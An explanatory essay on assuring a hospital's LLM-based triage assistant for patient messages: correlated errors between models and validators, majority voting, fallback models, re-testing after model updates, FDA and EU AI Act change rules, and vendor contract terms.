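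Human reviewers catch many mistakes, but not all. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human editing reduced clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were particularly hard to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

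The assistant's misses are also omissions, so a nurse who reads only flagged messages never sees them. If the assistant flags 20 messages a day, somebody would have to read the other 480 to find all the misses, which takes eight hours at one minute each. Reading a random tenth would take 48 minutes and find at most about a tenth of the misses. The nurse should probably not see the assistant's label before reading a message, because a "routine" label may lead her to skim it.

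Hospitals can't assume that the assistant will save enough time to make up for this review. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes one trial of AI-drafted replies to patients in which physicians spent more time reading and no less time replying. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that time savings were inconsistent and that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts.

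Review works best if the mistake can still be reversed when the nurse finds it. The nurse can easily move a message up the queue, but an automatic reply telling a patient that her symptoms can wait is harder to take back, because the patient may have gone to bed by then.

### When miss rates cannot be multiplied

Suppose a validator checks every message that the model leaves unflagged. An urgent message gets past both only if the model misses it and the validator does too:

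$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{model misses}) \times P(\text{validator misses} \mid \text{model misses}).$$

The second factor is the validator's miss rate on the messages that the model has already missed. The validator's miss rate on all urgent messages is easier to measure, but using it instead can be badly wrong, as the invented figures in the table show. Within each of the first two rows, the model and the validator fail independently.

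| Urgent messages | Share | Model misses | Validator misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly described | 90% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.002% |
| Unusually described | 10% | 5% | 82% | 4.1% |
| All | 100% | 0.59% | 10% | 0.41% |

Multiplying the two overall rates gives $0.59\% \times 10\% \approx 0.06\%$, or 0.6 misses per 1,000, which is within the hospital's limit. The true rate is 4.1 per 1,000. The validator misses 10% of all urgent messages but 70% of those the model misses, because most of the messages the model misses describe the symptoms in an unusual way. The hospital can avoid this error by testing the model and the validator together and counting the urgent messages that both miss.

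Littlewood and Rushby (2012) give the same explanation in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. If one channel fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands therefore do not justify a claim of one failure in a million.

They also describe a product that is valid. It requires a second channel so simple that it may have no relevant fault at all, in which case it never fails. Let $p$ be the first channel's failure rate and $q$ the probability that the second channel is imperfect. Whether the second channel contains a fault does not depend on which input arrives, so the system fails at a rate of at most

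$$p \times q,$$

even if an imperfect second channel would fail every time the first one does. The bound assumes that assessors know both values. If they are unsure of them, their doubts about one may be connected with their doubts about the other, which complicates the calculation.

Littlewood and Rushby developed the idea from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. The system has two channels, and either can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The other channel is hard-wired and much simpler.

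The hospital can use this argument for its timeout code. Suppose the model returns no usable label for 3 in 1,000 urgent messages, and assessors put the chance of a relevant fault in the timeout code at 1 in 100. The hospital would then lose at most 0.03 urgent messages per 1,000 this way. The argument does not extend to wrong labels, because a rule that recognises every emergency would have to cover every way of describing one, and nobody can list them all.

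### Repeated sampling and majority votes

The hospital could also ask the model several times and take the most common label. If the model flags a message with probability $p$ on each independent run, a majority of $n$ runs, with $n$ odd, flags it with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

For three runs, this is $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$.

| Share of single runs that flag the message | Majority of three | Majority of five |
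|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Taking a majority vote over several runs makes the model's more frequent answer still more frequent, whether or not it is right. Suppose two assistants each miss an average of 10 messages per 1,000. The first misses each of 100 messages on one run in ten, while the second misses the same 10 messages on every run. With a majority vote over five runs, the first assistant's average falls to 0.9 misses per 1,000 and the second's stays at 10.

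The hospital might prefer to raise an emergency flag if any of the five runs returns "urgent". The first assistant would then miss almost no urgent messages, but false alarms would increase. If a single run wrongly flags 2% of the 490 non-urgent messages a day, daily false alarms would rise from about 10 to 47, assuming these errors are random too. Either rule requires five model calls per message.

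### Do independent versions fail independently?

Using different programs or models should help with errors that one model makes every time. Knight and Leveson tested this idea long before language models existed. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The researchers ran each program on a million random test cases. Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

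Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once. Some programmers made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers could not assume independence, but not that multiple versions were useless.

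*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

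Voting nonetheless cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on a wider range of tasks, comprising 224 programming problems, and found a modest gain. Majority voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, the share was below 30%.

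Models also share mistakes when they answer questions directly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. A hospital that picks the two best models may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

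Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth. With $k$ models and an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. An unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while independent voters would have reached about 94%. Human readers disagreed on many of the items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were equivalent to only about two independent votes on similar tasks.

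A vote can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled products for online shops, a panel of 21 judges worth only 2.6 effective votes did better than every individual judge. Errors were less correlated between model families (0.34) than within them (0.53), so adding a model from another family helps more than adding a second prompt for the same model. The hospital has to measure whether voting helps on its own messages.

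It could also run two models and send every disagreement to a nurse, much as the Swedish railway turned its signals red. This catches emergencies that only one model misses but not those that both miss, because with only two labels, two wrong answers always agree. The engineering blog techtrenches.dev found no published case of a team using disagreement between models as a live alarm and reporting its false-alarm rate.

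### Switching to another model

A fallback keeps the assistant running when the main model returns errors, but only if the second route does not share the fault. Switching from one Claude model to another on the same API may not help if the whole service is failing, and even separate vendors can fail together. According to techtrenches.dev, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026. Incorrect error codes can also keep software from switching when it should. For about 50 minutes in June, a faulty rate limiter at OpenAI returned "too many requests" errors to users of its programming tool Codex. A program that responded by waiting would have stayed on the broken route.

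Switching to a fallback model only when an error occurs does not help if the first model returns valid but worse answers, because the software records each of them as a success. The fallback can cause the same problem if the hospital has never tested it, because it may miss more cases while every technical indicator looks normal.

How much this matters depends partly on how long the fallback runs. Suppose the main model misses 0.8 urgent messages per 1,000 and the fallback misses 5. If the fallback handles 0.5% of messages over a year, the average is 0.82, which is within the limit. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 after an American export directive, and the model returned to GitHub's programming assistant 19 days later. With 19 days on the fallback, the hospital's yearly average would be

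$$\frac{346}{365}\times 0.8 + \frac{19}{365}\times 5 \approx 1.02 \text{ per } 1{,}000,$$

which is over the limit. Patients who wrote during those 19 days would have faced a miss rate of 5 per 1,000, whatever the yearly average. Without tests, the hospital would not even know that the figure was 5.

The same model on another company's servers is a better first fallback, because the weights are the same and much of the evidence may carry over. The serving stack differs, so the hospital still has to run its tests there. A second model family also protects against a withdrawal, but the hospital has to maintain another prompt, contract and full set of test results.

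Having nurses read the messages may be the cheaper fallback for short outages. At 500 messages a day, a two-hour failure gives them about 40 extra messages to read, or more on a Monday morning. The system should log each switch to the second model with the time and exact model version, so that clinicians can find the messages that model handled if its answers later prove unreliable.

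## Keeping an assurance case valid when the model changes

A hospital that can switch between two models needs evidence for each, and its assurance case has to show which evidence belongs to which model. Aircraft software engineers rarely face this problem because they freeze the software after certification. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper about AI agents, traditional assurance cases assume that the system and the evidence stay fairly stable and that people manage the changes. A system that uses a rented language model may not stay stable, because the provider can change the model overnight. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 112 earlier studies, gives updates outside the system owner's control as one reason traditional cases do not suit AI.

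### Linking each piece of evidence to what it depends on

Bloomfield and Rushby count configuration management among the minimum requirements for trusting any system, because without it nobody knows what the evidence relates to. The hospital should therefore record every setting and version it can identify, along with the cloud platform and region. It can store a cryptographic hash of each file it controls, but it has no hash of the vendor's serving stack. For that stack, it can record only the dates of its tests and of the checks that found no change.

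The case can then list what each piece of evidence depends on and which events invalidate it.

| Evidence | What it depends on | What invalidates it |
|---|---|---|
| No miss in 3,000 urgent messages | The whole configuration, the mix of patients, the clinicians' labels | A new model or prompt, an alarm from the change monitor, a new guideline |
| A message without a valid label reaches a nurse after 60 seconds | Portal code | A new release of the portal |
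| The portal reads every permitted label correctly | Portal code, format of the reply | A new release or a new format |
| A nurse opens flagged messages within ten minutes | Staffing, number of flags | Fewer nurses or more flags |

The last row is easy to overlook after a model update because its evidence concerns nurses rather than the model. If a more cautious model flags 60 messages a day instead of 20, it may catch more emergencies, but nurses may take longer to reach each one.

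Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, Assurance 2.0, also records doubts about any part of the case, which it calls defeaters. Each defeater must be refuted or accepted as a remaining risk before the case is finished. The hospital could permanently keep the defeater "The vendor has changed the serving stack since our last test." It would consider this refuted for the time being after a clean daily check, and reopen it after an alarm.

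The hospital also has to state in the case who may act while a doubt is unresolved. It could let any engineer or nurse on duty restrict the assistant immediately, so that a nurse reads every message and the flags affect only the order in which messages are read. Only the head of clinical safety could lift the restriction, after seeing new test results. If nobody is available to read the messages, the duty manager would close the portal and direct patients to the telephone. Imposing a restriction should be easier than lifting it, because a late restriction can lead to a patient's death, while a needless one wastes staff time.

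Some changes, such as a gradual shift in how patients write, trigger no event. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) therefore recommends reassessing a system at regular intervals as well as after major changes.

### Four changes to the hospital's assistant

A change-impact analysis works out which evidence a change invalidates and what has to happen before normal use resumes.

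| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that remains | Before normal use | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New snapshot | Miss rate, rewording tests, joint tests of the model and its validator | The 60-second rule | Release tests, then 3,000 fresh urgent messages | Stay on the old snapshot |
| Edit to the prompt | The same | The 60-second rule | The same | Keep the old prompt |
| Change in the serving stack | The same, from the last clean check onwards | The 60-second rule | The same, beginning with the named cases | Restrict the assistant |
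| Parents begin to write about their children | Miss rate for children | Miss rate for adults, the 60-second rule | A new hazard analysis and labelled messages from parents | Send these messages to a nurse |

The prompt edit, even if it is only one sentence long, invalidates as much evidence as the new snapshot, because the model processes the whole prompt before every answer. The hospital receives about 3,650 urgent messages a year, enough for one full test. If it edited the prompt every month and tested each edit in full, it would need 36,000 urgent messages a year.

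The hospital can hold its edits and release them with the next snapshot. It can still test each change separately on old messages and reserve new messages for testing the final combination. If the hospital cannot delay an edit, it can temporarily make a weaker claim. Flagging all 300 urgent messages in a month would support a limit of 1 miss in 100, and a nurse would have to read the unflagged messages to compensate for the weaker claim.

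Unlike the other two changes, a serving change has already removed the old configuration by the time the hospital notices. The hospital cannot stay on the old version while it tests the new one, so the restriction has to begin at once.

When parents start using the portal for their children, the configuration stays the same and the change monitor raises no alarm. But the mix of inputs has changed, and so have the hazards, since a baby with a serious infection may only seem sleepy. The evidence for adults remains valid if the claim covers only adults and the portal can separate messages by the patient's age.

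### Software that keeps the case up to date

Checking these dependencies by hand takes time, and researchers have proposed software to help. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) dealt with programs that reconfigure themselves, and combined the original evidence with new evidence about each adaptation. Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea to advanced AI in 2024. According to Lee and colleagues, this dynamic safety case connects claims to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and a management system helps people revise the case when the AI system changes. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the semi-automated process on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability.

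*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) extends AdvoCATE, an existing tool for safety cases, by linking each indicator to the claims, assumptions and evidence it bears on. In the hospital, one indicator could be the share of messages that get no valid label within 60 seconds. If that share rises above the assumed rate, the software can mark every claim that relies on that rate.

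The number of missed emergencies is a much less dependable indicator, because the hospital counts only the misses that somebody finds. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) treats the use of indicators as a claim that needs its own argument, examines how that argument can fail, and proposes further indicators to check the first ones. For example, the hospital could track the share of unflagged messages that a clinician has reviewed. If that share is zero, a month with no recorded misses does not show that the system is safe.

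Other tools identify what needs retesting. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) demonstrates one on an automated parking system. When an engineer changes a requirement, the tool finds the parts of the case that depend on it and reruns the relevant verification. If the new result matches the old one, the tool can leave the higher-level claims unchanged. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes labelling each piece of evidence in advance with the estimated cost of producing it again. These methods save the most work when a system consists of separate parts. They would save the hospital little work after a model update, since most of its evidence depends on the weights.

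Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), tries to join scattered test results into one case automatically. Each result becomes a record that software can read. It contains the property tested, a description, the metric, the value, the conditions of the test, and evidence that includes a hash of the tested file. Rules then derive new records when developers change or combine components. In Zhao's example, a chatbot draws on 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate, and the developers add 2,000 that are 80% accurate. The software calculates

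$$\frac{0.95 \times 8000 + 0.80 \times 2000}{10000} = 0.92.$$

A different rule applies when models vote. If one model has a robustness score of 0.8 and another 0.6, Zhao considers the lower score a cautious choice for the pair. A dependency rule makes one record valid only if another is, so a good test score does not count if the model's training did not finish properly. When a component changes, the software rechecks only the records that depend on it and blocks a release that breaks the developers' policy.

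The bookkeeping is useful, but the rules can produce false confidence. The figure of 0.92 is an average over documents, so if most users ask about the new ones, the information they receive will be closer to 80% accurate. Using the lower score for a pair of models can also overstate its reliability. If the pair succeeds only when both models are right, and they fail on different items, its score is $0.8 + 0.6 - 1 = 0.4$. A team would have to test the combination to know its actual score.

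Zhao also describes a policy for responding automatically to errors after release. It sends an alert if the chatbot's live error rate exceeds 3% and restores the previous version if the rate exceeds 4%. The rate then rises from 2% to 5%, probably because users have begun to ask about topics that the chatbot's documents cover poorly. The previous version would get the same questions, so restoring it might not help. The response should depend on why the error rate rose, and here somebody needs to add documents.

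Zhao presents the chatbot as a proof of concept with illustrative figures. The parking tool runs real verification software, but on a system whose parts the developers control. The hospital could not even complete Zhao's record for a rented model, because it has no access to the weights it would need to hash and would have to trust the snapshot's name to identify the model.

### Approving changes in advance

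Medical regulators have a more established way to prepare for change. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the current edition of August 2025 retains. Software that sorts patients by urgency may count as a medical device, so the table shows what a plan for the assistant might contain.

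| Part of the plan | What FDA recommends | Possible content for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes that the maker can test | Replacing one snapshot with a named successor |
| Modification protocol | Methods for data, retraining, performance evaluation and updates, with limits fixed in advance | The release rules and the test on 3,000 urgent messages |
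| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and ways to reduce the risks | New misses among Polish messages, and the nurse who reads them |

After authorisation, the maker can carry out a listed change without returning to FDA if it follows the protocol and the results meet the limits. A significant change outside the plan is likely to need a new submission. Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", which allows FDA to seize it. Deciding not to make a planned change does not count as a departure.

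The plan must keep the device within its intended use, so extending the assistant from adults to children would probably need a separate submission. FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, but suggests setting clear boundaries for them. It also recommends telling users that the device has a plan, because an update may change how the device performs.

Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, has been through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the developers retrained the model and tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training. The new version had to meet the original's statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity, and do no worse than its predecessor in patient subgroups. This is close to what the hospital needs, except that Fibresolve's developers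 did the retraining themselves.

### When another company makes the change

A device maker that uses a vendor's hosted model can meet only part of these expectations. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* points out that a change control plan requires a documented process for training and updates, which vendors of hosted models often do not reveal. The maker can decide how to evaluate a new snapshot and when to adopt it, but cannot describe the vendor's training data or retraining methods.

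A plan could still work for announced snapshots. The maker would pin the current one, run the agreed tests on its successor and switch only if the successor passes. This depends on FDA accepting "a successor that passes these tests" as a specific modification, which is uncertain because two snapshots can differ in ways that neither the maker nor FDA can inspect. The maker also needs to prepare for the successor failing, because if the vendor then retires the old snapshot, the maker has to withdraw the function or obtain a new authorisation for a different model.

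The procedure does not work for unannounced changes to how the model is served, because they reach patients before anyone can test them. The maker can monitor for these changes and specify a safe response, but this only limits the harm afterwards and cannot replace prior approval. A maker can avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on its own servers.

FDA has begun to ask about this problem in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (Applied Clinical Trials, August 2026). Many of these devices rely on outside companies' models, which vary in transparency, and FDA and the device's developers may not know how such a model works (MedTech Dive). One option, according to the consultancy Innolitics (*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*), is to retest a modified device on the benchmarks it passed before authorisation. FDA asks separately about updates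 to outside models, because the vendor may trigger the change. An FDA advisory committee wants evidence that a device's results are repeatable, but acknowledged that makers may struggle to supply it for another company's model. Makers cannot yet rely on these questions and recommendations as rules.

### Changes under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar arrangement. Before a high-risk system enters use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined in advance and included in the technical documentation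 are exempt.

The Act does not specify how detailed that definition has to be. "Any later snapshot" might be too vague, while a list of exact model versions would be useless because the vendor has not built them yet. The concept has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device law, so a maker may have to judge the same update by two standards. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* discusses a proposal to add change control plans to that law, but only for changes that the maker could foresee when it applied.

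Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If the assistant's instructions give a miss rate and a model update raises the actual rate, the stated figure is wrong even if nobody has edited the hospital's software.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and, as The National Law Review reported that month, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The hospital should prepare for the 2027 date, because the Act's list includes the triage of emergency patients.

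Companies that supply general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these companies lets them do a lighter assessment when a new model is at least as safe as one they have already fully assessed. That comparison concerns large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it gives the hospital no evidence about missed emergencies.

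### What banks have to do

Banks have long managed the risks of statistical models, but their main American guidance doesn't cover language models. The Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

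The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage generative AI under their general duties. The regulators plan to request comments on the subject, and in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

The Federal Reserve's principles for other models would suit a language model reasonably well. A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the bank should tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank that buys a model may not receive its code or data, but the Federal Reserve still expects it to understand the model's design, have it validated and compare its outputs with real outcomes.

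FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, addresses language models directly in its risk catalogue. Its entry *Foundation Model Versioning* covers unannounced changes by vendors. It warns that a bank relying entirely on the vendor's evaluations leaves the vendor responsible for consistent behaviour, and that poor version records make past decisions hard to explain to an auditor. Another entry, *Non-Deterministic Behaviour*, gives the example of a compliance question whose answers refer to different regulations on different runs.

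If a customer disputes a refusal that a language model recommended eight months ago, the bank may be unable to reproduce the recommendation because the model snapshot is no longer available, and even the same snapshot might give a different answer. The bank therefore has to keep a record of the original input, output and model version.

### What a contract could add

A contract can give a customer some of the time and information that an assurance case needs. The table compares useful terms with vendors' published practice. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

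| Contract term | Use in the hospital | What vendors offer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before retirement | Time to test the successor | At least 60 days from Anthropic; six months from OpenAI for most models, though sometimes less in practice |
| A log of serving changes | Matching an alarm to a cause, or testing before the change | OpenAI lists some changes; Anthropic says that routing, filters and sampling can change under a fixed name |
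| Extended access | Returning to the old model after a failed update | Dedicated capacity from OpenAI in some cases; later retirement on some cloud platforms |
| Access for evaluation | Comparing old and new models on the same messages | Customers can usually call both until the old one shuts down, but GPT-6 Astra returns no log probabilities |
| Incident reports | Finding the messages that a fault may have affected | Detailed public accounts from Anthropic after some faults |

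The log of serving changes is probably the most valuable addition, because the hospital could check it after an alarm before searching its own software. The contract could require the vendor to notify the hospital when the vendor's own tests show a change in outputs, and to record all other changes in a dated log. This is more realistic than requiring advance notice of every change, which would overwhelm a hospital and which vendors would be unlikely to accept.

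Longer notice would also help, but the hospital is unlikely to get a contract that provides enough. It receives 600 urgent messages in 60 days. Even if the new model misses none of them, that result supports an upper limit of only about 1 in 200 on the miss rate.

### Testing in full or updating sooner

The case for repeating every test is that new weights can affect any answer, and a higher average score can hide new misses. The update itself is also a hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, in which a faulty security update disabled millions of computers, as a reason to include update delivery in the risk assessment.

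Keeping the old version can also be dangerous. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends weighing the risk of an update against the risk of going without it, for example when engineers have found a critical flaw. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that poorly designed approval procedures can keep improvements from patients. The cost of approval already leads many European manufacturers to sell devices with static models, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. Such models can become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's adverse event database does not capture gradual decline because such decline is not a reportable event.

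Suppose the hospital discovers that its present model misses 3 urgent messages per 1,000. A new snapshot probably misses only 1, but there is a chance $q$ that it misses 10. Over the 300 days of a full test, the hospital receives 3,000 urgent messages. The old model would miss 9 of them, and the new one would miss 3 or 30. Switching immediately leads to fewer expected misses if

$$3(1-q) + 30q < 9,$$

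which means that $q$ is below about 22%. The hospital cannot calculate $q$ from the vendor's benchmarks, but the release tests would quickly expose a model as poor as the bad case. With 300 urgent messages from its archive, it would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss at a rate of 10 per 1,000.

The hospital can therefore run the release tests, switch to the new model and have a nurse read every message until the full test is complete. This protects patients from both models' mistakes, but at one minute per message it takes about 2,500 hours of nursing time. Labelling 150,000 old messages in advance would take just as long and also yield 3,000 urgent ones, but the hospital could then finish the full test within days of a new snapshot's release.
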